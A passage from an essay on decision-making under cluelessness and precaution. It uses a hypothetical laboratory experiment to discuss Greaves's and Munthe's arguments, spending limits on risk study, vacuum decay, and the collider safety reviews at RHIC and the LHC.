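Philosophers have examined the same question under the name of cluelessness, which means having no grounds to say which of two actions has better consequences overall. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can never know most of the consequences of their actions, and that consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, therefore cannot guide anyone. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, thinks this is too pessimistic and uses statistical theory to argue that we can have good reason to believe certain patterns of action have certain tendencies, even when we can't predict individual effects.

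Greaves gives the most detailed answer to Lenman in *Cluelessness*, where she first concedes much of his argument. She uses the example of helping an old lady across the road to show why the effects of an act do not die away like ripples on a pond, as some earlier philosophers hoped they would. The help delays both people by some seconds, and they in turn delay others, some of whom will very likely conceive a different child that day as a result. Everything that child goes on to do is then a consequence of the help.

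These effects do not actually cancel out, either. Greaves compares them with a random walk, in which each step goes one unit up or one unit down with equal probability. The average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, and is about 80 units after 10,000 steps. Effects that no one could foresee therefore almost certainly account for most of the actual difference between helping and not helping, and the same must be true of the laboratory's experiment.

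Greaves argues that for any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. If each story has credence p and the dictator would do D units of harm, helping and not helping each have an expected loss of pD. The expected difference between them is therefore zero, however large D is. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness, and she thinks they are no obstacle to acting on the effects we can foresee.

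Giving the two stories equal credence requires some principle of indifference, a rule that possibilities should get equal credence when there is no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman and many others reject the principle because in its general form it leads to contradictions. For example, if someone is about to take a book from a shelf and all you know is that each cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a credence of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth.

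Greaves concludes that the principle should be restricted rather than rejected. If you know only that someone will toss a coin with one side labelled heads, any credence in heads other than one half looks arbitrary, and the statistics behind medical trials rely on similar assumptions. Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends the principle more grudgingly, arguing that nobody can justify it independently but that practical rationality cannot do without it. Greaves admits that we do not know how to state the right restriction in most cases of interest, but she thinks precise counterparts clearly satisfy it.

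The problem is different in cases of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are some specific reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, some specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The charity's evaluators count the young children whose deaths it prevents, but preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population for decades, with effects that may be good or bad and may be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments that the world has too many people are not mirror images of the arguments that it has too few. No plausible principle requires a credence of one half in a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

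### Which kind an unspecified side effect belongs to

Some of the experiment's unknown effects are clearly symmetrical, as in the example of the old lady at the kerb. Both running the experiment and cancelling it affect when the technicians go home, whom they meet and which children are born. For every way a technician's late train could lead to disaster, there is an exactly matching way an early train could.

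The effect that the person in the laboratory fears is harder to classify. q and r are not credences in exact counterparts, although the feared effect and its opposite can look equally speculative because nobody has described a mechanism. The experiment would cause the catastrophe by setting off some destructive process. Refraining would leave a catastrophe in place only if a separate danger were already on its way and the experiment, or something people learn from it, could stop it.

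There are also general reasons to expect harm or benefit without naming a mechanism. The experiment is new and may create conditions that have never occurred before, but new knowledge sometimes protects people from dangers they did not know they faced. These reasons differ in kind, and there is no agreed way to weigh them, which is how Greaves describes complex cluelessness. Cluelessness about an unspecified side effect of a novel experiment is therefore probably complex. The case for calling it simple would be much stronger if the experiment merely repeated something that people or nature had done countless times.

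Greaves's definition of a foreseeable effect supports the same conclusion. For the purposes of expected value, she counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think it more likely on one course of action than on another, even if it is extremely unlikely on both. If novelty gave clear reason to think q larger than r, the argument for cancellation would not cover the danger, despite its tiny probability. The classification may also be unstable, since *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

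### Why no known difference is not the same as no difference

The cancellation version needs q and r to be almost equal. If both are around 10^−12, they must agree to about one part in a trillion, because a gap of 10^−24 is enough to offset the experiment's whole benefit. Knowing of no reason for a gap does not show that they agree this closely, just as not knowing which of two mountains is higher does not show that they are the same height.

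Bostrom made this point in a passage on infinite values that Vinding quotes. He wrote that it would be "almost miraculous" if the many factors affecting such outcomes always cancelled out exactly. If they don't, the decision may rest on the slightest hunch, which he found more counterintuitive than resting it on a solid conviction.

In simple cases, Greaves's precise counterparts explain how q and r could be exactly equal without coincidence. Symmetry makes them equal, just as it gives each side of an unexamined coin a probability of exactly one half. But the symmetry has to cover nearly everything. Suppose q is 10^−12 and all but a millionth of it comes from stories with precise counterparts in r. That leaves 10^−18 unmatched. If the corresponding part of r is 10% smaller, q exceeds r by 10^−19, and the extra expected loss from running the experiment is 10^11 units, or 100,000 times the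 benefit. If it is 10% larger, the laboratory has an equally strong reason to run the experiment, and would still have one if the experiment brought no ordinary benefit.

Few people would want to decide in this way. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds a similar problem with precautionary rules. He proves results showing that two plausible versions are hard to reconcile with *any* trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Vinding's solution is to disregard sufficiently small credences. He compares credences to models in physics, which are reliable only within a certain range, and doubts that anyone can tell credences apart at the nineteenth decimal place. He thinks someone with only a tiny credence that one action is infinitely better than another should look for better reasons before acting on it.

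His doubt about precision is reasonable, but it counts against the cancellation version too. If nobody can tell credences apart at that scale, nobody can know that q and r agree to within 10^−24. Unless the laboratory also adopts a rule for ignoring differences that small, it has two credences it cannot compare, which does not yet give it a reason to run the experiment.

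## The case for precaution with a spending limit

A laboratory that cannot compare q with r can wait and try to find out more before deciding whether to run the experiment, as people who favour precaution with a limit recommend. They have difficulty explaining why someone who believes that 10^30 units are at stake should ever stop studying. Munthe, who argued with Häggström about Pascal's wager, calls this the black hole challenge.

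### How one risk can absorb everything

Munthe starts from what he calls a knowledge gap, where someone has to decide without knowing all the relevant facts. The size of the gap depends on how she judges outcomes. If she only needs to know roughly how many years of life a treatment adds, a reliable range leaves no gap, but if she needs an exact figure, the same range leaves one. Every real decision involves some gap, so she has to choose whether to accept it or delay while she narrows it, and how much time and money to spend narrowing it.

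Institutions usually settle by routine when to stop gathering evidence. Drug regulators ask for certain types of evidence and courts follow rules of procedure, and then they decide. Nobody can show that they stop at exactly the right point, but Munthe finds this acceptable because, sooner or later, reaching a decision matters more than being more certain.

He thinks this justification fails for existential risks, which he defines as knowledge gaps that include a possibility of "ultimate harm", the loss of everything or almost everything of value. He criticises writers who consider only the end of humanity, so his argument extends easily to all civilisations. When the possible harm is ultimate, making a decision never seems more important than studying the risk further. Some doubt remains after every study, and the stakes that justified the last study justify another. Each such risk therefore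 takes up all the resources that people could have used for other things.

Expected value supports this only in part. Suppose q is 10^−12 and r is zero. Without further study, the laboratory does best to cancel the experiment and forgo its benefit of 10^6 units. A perfect study could at most recover that benefit by showing that the experiment is safe, so nobody should spend more than 10^6 units on it. But if r is also 10^−12, cancelling could lead to catastrophe too. A perfect study would then be worth about 10^18 units, because it would reveal which option, if either, led to catastrophe, and the laboratory would have reason to spend all it owned and could borrow on the study.

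Doing nothing does not remove natural threats such as meteorites. Even if r is zero, a civilisation that cancels this experiment because of an unnamed danger has the same reason to cancel the next one. It loses only 10^6 units each time, but it may eventually give up every new technology.

### The price of precaution

Munthe uses the phrase "price of precaution" for everything people pay or give up to avoid or study a risk. It includes the direct cost of the investigation, any new risks the investigation creates, and the benefits people lose or receive late. His example is an agricultural biotechnology that would reduce pesticide use but might damage ecosystems. Farmers keep spraying pesticides during the several years ecologists spend studying it.

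Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, argues that we have some moral reason not to impose risks on others until someone has shown that the risks are not too serious, and that an acceptable principle must balance this reason against what we would give up by taking precautions. He rejects the philosopher Hans Jonas's absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however unlikely, because it would forbid every option.

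### Why efficiency and thresholds do not supply a limit

The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* has the most developed account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions.

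The laboratory cannot consistently use Manson's catastrophe principle to justify cancelling the experiment, because the principle gives equal reason not to cancel it. The principle cannot justify delaying the experiment for a year of study either, because the delay might also be fatal. The laboratory needs a rule that requires more than the mere possibility of catastrophe, such as some evidence that the experiment creates conditions that do not occur in nature.

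Efficiency would stop the laboratory from paying for two reviews when one would do. Munthe objects that it only minimises the cost of a given level of precaution and doesn't determine what that level should be. It can favour the cheapest way to carry out a three-month review or a thirty-year research programme, but it can't settle which of the two to choose. In *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification* (2015), his review of Steel's book, Munthe adds that people can specify the required harm and evidence in countless ways, each leading to different precautions at very different prices. Choosing between them takes an ethical argument, which he thinks Steel tries to avoid.

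In his review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Neil Manson finds a similar gap in how Steel uses the word "catastrophe". Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he does not count the estimated cost of an effective carbon tax, 1% to 3.5% of gross global product by 2050, as an economic catastrophe. Manson asks what makes something a catastrophe of either kind, and how to compare the two. Without an answer, it's hard to check whether a precaution is consistent, because that depends on whether its own side effects count as catastrophic.

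A regulator could instead ignore every risk below a fixed probability, known as a *de minimis* threshold. Such a rule is easy to apply, laboratories can plan around it, and it treats similar cases alike. However, Munthe's complaint against Häggström, that such thresholds are arbitrary, applies here too. Munthe sees no way to choose a threshold except by asking how much time and money people should spend on clarifying remote possibilities, which is what the threshold was supposed to determine.

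Steel objects instead that a threshold gives contradictory advice whenever the precaution's harms also cross it. Suppose q and r are both 10^−12. With a threshold of 10^−15, both dangers count, and the rule requires the laboratory to avoid both running the experiment and cancelling it. With a threshold of 10^−9, neither counts, and the laboratory goes ahead. A threshold for single experiments also doesn't account for Taleb and colleagues' point that small risks add up when people take them repeatedly.

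We can filter threats without using a number. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik would take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. Plausibility here depends on scientific arguments such as precedent, analogy and coherence with other knowledge, so a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. This seems a better test for deciding whether to begin a study. The fear of a wholly unspecified effect would probably fail it, unless the experiment resembled earlier ones that had surprised people. But the test does not determine when a study should end.

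### Ten options, one of them good enough

Munthe's first solution builds on his earlier theory of the ethics of risk. One version of that theory gives larger harms progressively more weight, but he sets it aside because it would make the black hole stronger. The other version uses the idea of a "good enough" option.

He imagines ten options for a new technology, labelled O0 to O9. O0 is to use it at once and O9 is never to use it. From O1 to O8, people use more and more time and resources to study the threat and ways of managing it. Suppose O5 is good enough, given everything at stake, including the value of a well-founded decision. It would then be irresponsible to choose less study, and the risks left unexamined would be harder to justify than if O5 had not been available. Choosing more study would mean giving up too much. After the study in O5, people decide on the evidence they have,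 knowing that they could have got more.

The table applies this to the experiment, assuming that each year of delay loses 3% of the benefit, or 30,000 units. Both this rate and the study costs are illustrative.

| Option | What the laboratory does | Cost of study | Benefit lost | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | Runs the experiment now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O3 | Asks outsiders for a three-month review | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
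| O5 | Studies it for a year and tries a smaller version | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| O7 | Studies it for ten years | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| O9 | Never runs it | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The totals leave out any risk from the study itself. The smaller version in O5, for example, might cause the effect the laboratory fears.

To explain what makes O5 good enough, Munthe considers a standard that is relative to the stakes and options in each decision, so that there is always a good enough option and it is always some sort of compromise. He gives two cases where this seems wrong. If everyone already lived to 300, and a technology with unclear risks might extend that to 400 or 500, every option would be more than good enough and hardly any extra risk would be worth taking. If the lifespans were instead 30, 40 and 50, no option would be good enough. Under the relative standard, a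 compromise would still count as good enough in both cases.

Existential risk makes the problem worse. If the reasons for study are almost infinitely strong, a compromise between them and the opposing reasons is no longer moderate. Suppose the laboratory sets its budget at half the value of a perfect study. When q and r are both 10^−12, a perfect study is worth 10^18 units, so the budget is 5 × 10^17 units, or 500 billion times the experiment's benefit, and a budget that grows with the stakes in this way does not effectively limit spending.

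Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, under which further precaution becomes drastically harder to justify beyond a certain point, however large the possible harm. He argues that we need not close public services, or neglect clean drinking water and antibiotic resistance, to prepare for a migration to the stars that might save humanity from a meteorite. The laboratory could treat a danger as adequately studied once independent specialists have looked for a mechanism and a smaller trial has produced no unexpected results.

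The disadvantage is that the amount of study no longer depends on the stakes, so the same standard would apply whether the experiment threatened one civilisation or a thousand. Munthe softens this by making further study harder to justify rather than forbidding it, but he admits he has not worked out what makes an option good enough.

### Limits set in advance

His second solution relies instead on facts about people. In computer security, a seemingly ideal rule demanding long, unique passwords may protect people less well than a less demanding rule, because people respond by writing their passwords down in many places. Precautions against existential risk also have to be ones that people will carry out.

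According to Munthe, people are more willing to begin an ambitious project if they have a concrete plan for when it will end and when they may leave it. Once they have begun, they tend to keep finding reasons to continue unless somebody fixed the end beforehand. Without end-points and exit-points, they may therefore refuse to engage with existential risks at all, for fear that the task could take everything they have, and they may also spend far too much on lesser dangers they have already begun to study. Setting limits in advance should help with both problems.

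He finds this slightly more promising than the first solution because the limits can be somewhat arbitrary. They only have to work reasonably well, so nobody has to prove that a stopping date in June is better than one in July. He supports the psychological claims by inviting readers to think of examples, not with experiments. Both tendencies are familiar from large public projects, but how strongly they affect work on existential risk is an empirical question.

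The laboratory might set aside 20,000 units and twelve months for its study. The study would end with a report on whether the experiment creates conditions new to nature, whether any effect could spread, and whether the smaller trial went as predicted. The laboratory could stop after three months if the outside specialists had found nothing worth following up. If the specialists found a specific mechanism, they could ask for more time.

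The laboratory must also decide in advance what to do if the study finds nothing. Even then, q might be 10^−12, and somebody who accepts the caution argument would still cancel the experiment. The laboratory would then lose the whole benefit of 10^6 units despite keeping to its study budget. The limit can change this decision only if it covers everything the laboratory gives up for precaution, including forgone benefits. With a total limit of 50,000 units, the laboratory would run the experiment unless the study found a specific reason not to.

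All unnamed dangers also have to share one budget. If each new worry had its own allowance of 50,000 units, twenty worries would use up the experiment's benefit, and people can invent worries faster than anyone can study them.

Much of this remains arbitrary, including the sum, the date and what counts as a specific mechanism. The laboratory should at least avoid taking precautions against the same harm more than once. Manson complains that Steel's approach could count the same potential harm two or three times, because precaution influences the scientific assessment, the choice of decision rule and the general approach to regulation. If the physicists have already raised their estimate of q as a precaution, the managers should not increase the budget for the same reason.

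### Why the limit should bind

A defender of extreme caution will ask why spending should stop at 50,000 units when the expected loss is 10^18. One answer is that the money could also reduce other dangers. If spending 50,000 units on a known threat to humanity lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would reduce the expected loss by 10^27 × 10^−9, or 10^18 units, as much as removing the whole danger from the experiment. Her own concern about expected losses therefore gives her a reason to limit spending on this one danger.

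But this only moves resources from one existential risk to another, and clean water still gets none. Limiting total spending on existential risk requires the moral claim behind Munthe's first solution, that ordinary needs still carry some weight however large the possible harm. That claim contradicts the caution argument's fourth premise, that possible losses count in full proportion to their probability. Munthe's examples make the claim attractive but do not explain what is wrong with the premise.

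She can accept his second solution without giving up the premise. She can agree that people will do nothing unless the task has an end, and accept a limit as the most they will tolerate. The limit would then depend on human weakness, and she would want to raise it whenever people became more patient. This is enough for a working policy, but he would be conceding her view of what an ideally disciplined civilisation should do.

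Another approach limits the kind of precaution instead of its cost. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) discusses Munthe's point that measures against one risk can create others. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. He relies partly on the view that it is especially wrong to expose people to extreme suffering without their consent for someone else's benefit. For example, speeding through traffic may be justified to save an injured passenger from chronic pain, but not to intensify someone's pleasure. His rule gives a reason to reject some precautions outright, such as brutal policing of laboratories, but would not stop a harmless study from continuing indefinitely.

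### Why study this danger and not its opposite

Someone who accepts the symmetry reply will ask why the laboratory looks for catastrophes that the experiment might cause but not for those it might avert. In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe accepts that precaution "cuts both ways", because halting a technology may leave people without something they need to protect them from an extreme risk. He also suggests giving harms more weight than benefits of equal size. Most people would treat a gamble that could either double everything they own or lose it all differently from an even bet for a small sum. Giving harms more weight might justify giving up part of an ordinary benefit for safety, but it does not favour q over r when both are credences in a catastrophe.

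A better answer is that studying the experiment does not commit anyone to cancelling it. The laboratory can ask the specialists to look for protective uses as well as dangers. They will probably learn more about the dangers, because they can inspect the equipment, whereas a catastrophe that the experiment would avert could come from anywhere. This argument depends on what people can find out, and doesn't require q to be larger than r.

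The symmetry reply still bears on the delay. Let d be the chance that the study would detect a real danger in the experiment, and let t be the share of avertable catastrophes that would strike while the laboratory waits. If the laboratory will run the experiment unless it finds a danger, the expected gain from the study, before its ordinary price, is:

(q × d − r × t) × 10^30

When q equals r, the study helps only if d is greater than t. If one in a hundred of the avertable catastrophes would strike during a year's delay, the study needs more than a 1% chance of detecting a real danger. That may be too much to expect when nobody can say what to look for, although a smaller trial with wide monitoring could reveal an effect no one had predicted. The laboratory can avoid the delay by doing the study while it is still building its equipment. Then t is zero, and even a small chance of detecting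 a danger favours the study.

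## Whether anything a civilisation does could reach all the others

The figure of 10^30 units rests on the assumption that one accident could destroy a thousand civilisations. If the laboratory's worst possible accident would harm only the Earth, the loss would be humanity's own future, worth 10^27 units in the example. Whether the larger figure is right depends on how far any effect can spread, and on whether an effect that spread that far would destroy the civilisations it reached.

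### How far an effect can spread

Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years applies to anything that leaves Earth today, including messages, spacecraft and disasters. Ord estimates that the region within it contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10^21 stars. For a thousand civilisations to be at risk, there would have to be about one for every 10^18 stars, and nobody knows whether civilisations are more or less common than that. If they are much rarer than one in 10^21 stars, we should expect no others within reach. The accident would then destroy only our own future and those of any civilisations that would have arisen later.

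Most of the harm would also take billions of years to arrive. Half the maximum distance is 8.25 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius has an eighth of the region's volume. Anything from Earth would take more than eight billion years to reach the galaxies in the other seven-eighths, and longer still because of the expansion of space. A civilisation there would lose only what remained of its future by then. That would be nearly all of its future if it could have lasted a trillion years, but a small part if it could have lasted ten billion.

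Effects that travel slower than light can reach fewer galaxies. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) lists a hostile race of space-colonising robots among possible catastrophes. If such robots left Earth and kept up half the speed of light relative to the galaxies they passed, they could cover at most half the distance light could, and reach at most an eighth as many galaxies.

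### How a vacuum could decay

Vacuum decay is the best-known candidate for an accident that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Physicists describe particles as small disturbances in fields that extend through all of space. The vacuum is the arrangement these fields settle into when nothing disturbs them, and it determines which particles can exist, how heavy they are and how they interact.

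Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass, to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. If you push the boulder slightly up the slope, it rolls back. But there may be a lower valley on the far side of the hill. In that case our vacuum is a metastable "false vacuum", meaning it can last for an extremely long time even though a lower-energy state exists.

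The hill between the valleys is an energy barrier. To get past it, the fields in some small region would have to rearrange themselves into the lower-energy state and form a bubble. Most bubbles would vanish at once, because making the wall of a bubble costs energy. If the wall costs σ units of energy per unit of area, and the change of state releases ε units per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has the energy:

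E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

The energy needed to make the bubble's wall grows with the square of the radius, while the energy released grows with the cube. Above a radius of R = 2σ/ε, a growing bubble therefore releases more energy than it uses. If σ and ε are both 1, a bubble of radius 1 shrinks away and a bubble of radius 3 expands. The essay *Destroying the universe* compares this with the bubbles in a fizzy drink, which redissolve unless they reach a critical size.

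Once a bubble is past that size, the energy it releases drives its wall outwards at close to the speed of light. Nobody would see the wall coming, because its light would arrive only just before it did. Inside the bubble, particles and forces would be so different that chemistry as we know it would be impossible.

The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia found in 1980 that the inside of the bubble would probably collapse under its own gravity. Their paper, which *Destroying the universe* quotes, therefore ruled out even the "stoic comfort" that the new vacuum might in time contain something capable of joy. If they are right, no later civilisation would develop inside the bubble to make up for part of the loss. Strumia (2023) notes in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that a black hole can form inside the bubble while the wall carries on expanding, so the collapse would not save anyone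 outside.

A bubble can form spontaneously through quantum tunnelling, a random process in which a system passes through an energy barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, though still in the extremely distant future. For the laboratory's choice, it matters only whether a civilisation could trigger decay, since spontaneous decay would happen whether or not the experiment ran.

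### A survey of twenty physicists

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) put this question to experts in what they believe is the first structured survey on the subject, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. Of the 105 researchers they approached, 20 replied, and 85% of those had published on vacuum decay.

On average, the respondents gave a probability of 45.6% that our vacuum is metastable, but few had a positive reason for an answer near that average. Seven people gave answers between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, predicts metastability given the measured particle masses. Seven answered between 0% and 10%, and many of them doubted that the Standard Model holds at energies so far beyond any experiment. The remaining six chose 50%, often because they thought nobody could know.

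Stone and colleagues then asked, assuming the vacuum is metastable, how likely it was that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger its decay, on purpose or by accident. Eleven of the twenty respondents answered zero. Four of these argued that anything a civilisation could do has already happened somewhere in the universe, so decay would have started long ago. The five who answered between 90% and 100% argued that a determined enough civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow.

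Stone and colleagues report a mean answer of 18.8% to this question, but this cannot be right if they describe the individual answers correctly. The table adds up the answers they describe, using the lowest value in each range and counting the two undescribed answers as zero.

| Answer | Respondents | Smallest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 90–100% | 5 | 450 |
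| Not described | 2 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 510 |

Dividing 510 by 20 gives a mean of at least 25.5%. The forum version, Stone, Wright and Saleh's *Vacuum Decay*, repeats the 18.8% figure, the eleven zeros and the five answers of 90% or more. Those five alone would bring the mean to at least 22.5%, so the discrepancy isn't a misprint in only one version.

The published standard deviation of 42 points is also too large for a mean of 18.8%. Answers between 0% and 100% with that mean could have a standard deviation of at most about 40 points. If the five high answers averaged 95% and the two missing answers were close to zero, the mean would be about 27% and the standard deviation about 42 points. The most likely explanation is that the mean is wrong and the counts are right, but only the raw data could confirm this.

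Twenty replies, more than half of them zero, would be a weak basis for any average. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared journalists would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to lower their estimates. Researchers in China couldn't open the online form. The forum version gives a mean of 36.3% for the second question among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own answers highly, but this figure may contain the same error.

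These percentages concern what a civilisation with unlimited technology could do. The laboratory has ordinary equipment, so none of them is an estimate of q. Stone and colleagues consider the results irrelevant to whether current or planned physics facilities are safe. But the survey shows that experts disagree about whether the most far-reaching accident is possible at all, so it would be unreasonable either to assume that it is or to dismiss the possibility.

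### What earlier safety reviews could establish

Physicists have several times had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world. In the 1940s, before the first atomic bomb test, Emil Konopinski and colleagues at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), they gave convincing arguments from established physics that it would not, but they also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

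The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can find no basis in the analysis for calculating such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, one of the leading physicists at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too large. In any case, a burning atmosphere would have been a disaster only for the Earth.

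The question of harm to other civilisations became relevant with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Before starting the machine, the laboratory commissioned a report from a panel of physicists (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). The report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), covered black holes, vacuum decay and "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. A black hole or strangelet would threaten the Earth, while vacuum decay would threaten everyone it could reach.

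Jaffe and colleagues used cosmic rays, fast particles that collide with one another and with stars and planets, to limit the estimated risk that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. They cite Piet Hut and Martin Rees's estimate that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which effects could have reached us by now. If each collision had a chance p of starting a decay, we would expect 10^47 × p decays in our past. There has been none, so p is unlikely to be much above 10^−47. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions over its lifetime, so the total risk is at most about 2 × 10^−36.

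In the running example, that risk would be tiny even with a thousand civilisations at stake. Multiplying 2 × 10^−36 by 10^30 gives an expected loss of two millionths of a unit, against a benefit of a million units. If the argument works, the laboratory can run any experiment whose collisions have already happened often enough in nature.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, used the same argument for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They estimated that cosmic rays have repeated the collider's entire planned programme about 100,000 times on Earth and 10^31 times across the visible universe. They also addressed a weakness in the comparison, which is that any new particle made when a cosmic ray hits a planet keeps moving fast and may fly straight through, while a collider could make one slow enough to stay. This matters for black holes and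 strangelets, and they answered it partly by pointing to very dense stars, which would have stopped even fast-moving black holes. It matters much less for vacuum decay, because a large enough bubble would expand whatever its initial speed.

### Why our survival is biased evidence

The cosmic-ray argument relies on the absence of a catastrophe in our past, but we could not have observed one. Nobody could survive a decay of the vacuum, so even if such decays happened often, everyone alive would find that none had yet reached them.

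*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened at some past time, and let Q be the probability that it would have left the way open for us to exist. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that it happened, given that we are here, is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is one half and Q is one in a hundred. Then only about 1% of observers would find the catastrophe in their past, even though it struck half of the worlds like theirs. If Q is zero, as it is for vacuum decay, none of them would find it, whatever the value of P. They therefore can't learn anything about how often the catastrophe happens from its absence in their past alone. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw in an argument pivotal to RHIC's safety assessment.

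Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. For black holes and strangelets, they used the other planets in the solar system. None has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and we would probably have survived to notice if one had. This method fails for vacuum decay, because we could see a bubble destroy another planet only at the moment it destroyed us.

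For vacuum decay they instead used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay struck each region of space about once every billion years on average, a region would have a chance of e^−9.1, or roughly 1 in 9,000, of lasting until the Earth formed. Its chance of lasting the first 5 billion years would be e^−5, about 60 times higher. Nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed much earlier than ours, and the Earth's late formation would be a remarkable coincidence.

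Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes of this kind strike less often than about once in a billion years. The time it takes for observers to evolve drops out of the calculation, so they did not have to guess it. They had to assume that we are typical observers, and they had only one civilisation's date to work with.

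To apply the result to colliders, they assumed that natural events are at least a thousand times more likely than a collider to cause such a disaster. This gives a limit of 10^−12 a year, and 10^−12 × 10^30 is 10^18 units, a trillion times the benefit of the experiment. But the factor of a thousand is a low figure meant to cover all three dangers. For vacuum decay, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by about 5 × 10^35. The bias from our survival invalidates the original reasoning, but correcting for it should loosen the original limit by only roughly a factor of twelve, from 2 × 10^−36 to about 2.5 × 10^−35, because a decay every 1.1 billion years would mean about a dozen over the age of the universe.

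In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objects to using that date to estimate such risks. A supernova cannot sterilise a planet that does not exist yet, so frequent supernovae would not make late-forming planets rarer. The inference works only for a catastrophe, such as vacuum decay, that ruins a region before its planets form. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only where the other evidence fails, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes. His objection therefore defeats the general argument but not the part about vacuum decay, which would affect every civilisation within its reach.

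There is also a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on our survival. Strumia calculates that, in the Standard Model, a bubble large enough to grow must contain about a thousand Higgs particles acting together. He puts the chance that a collision between two particles produces such a state at around e^−1000. Even on the most generous assumptions, there have been fewer than e^160 cosmic-ray collisions at the relevant energies, so the expected number of decays from all of them is below about e^−840. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the calculation or the theory behind it is wrong.

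These arguments cover only what nature has already done. Strumia concludes that collisions of a thousand particles at such energies have never happened anywhere, so evidence from cosmic rays doesn't apply to them. He discusses how a far more advanced civilisation might arrange one, but calls the idea futuristic and unrealistic. *Destroying the universe* agrees that astrophysical evidence puts no limit on carefully engineered collisions of many particles. It considers it very unlikely that anyone could trigger decay with the resources of the Earth or the solar system, but puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could do it deliberately at about 25%. That figure is one person's judgement, based on several guesses about physics that nobody can yet test.

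If the laboratory plans only to collide pairs of particles at energies below those of cosmic rays, it has strong evidence that the experiment will not start a decay. But it has to rely on theory if it plans to prepare matter in a state that has never existed before.

### How reassuring a small limit is

Kent criticised the RHIC reviews mainly over strangelets, for which the evidence was weaker. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a parallel review by Arnon Dar and colleagues, put the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten years at less than 2 × 10^−8 and concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Kent multiplied this limit by the world's population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. The same calculation with the most cautious limit from Jaffe and colleagues, 10^−5, gave as many as 60,000.

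Dar and colleagues had also written that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 2 × 10^−8 per ten-year run, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one. The first version of the review by Jaffe and colleagues said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, and said in the revised version that they did not attempt to decide what limit would be acceptable. Kent was troubled that the government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had not drawn attention to the change.

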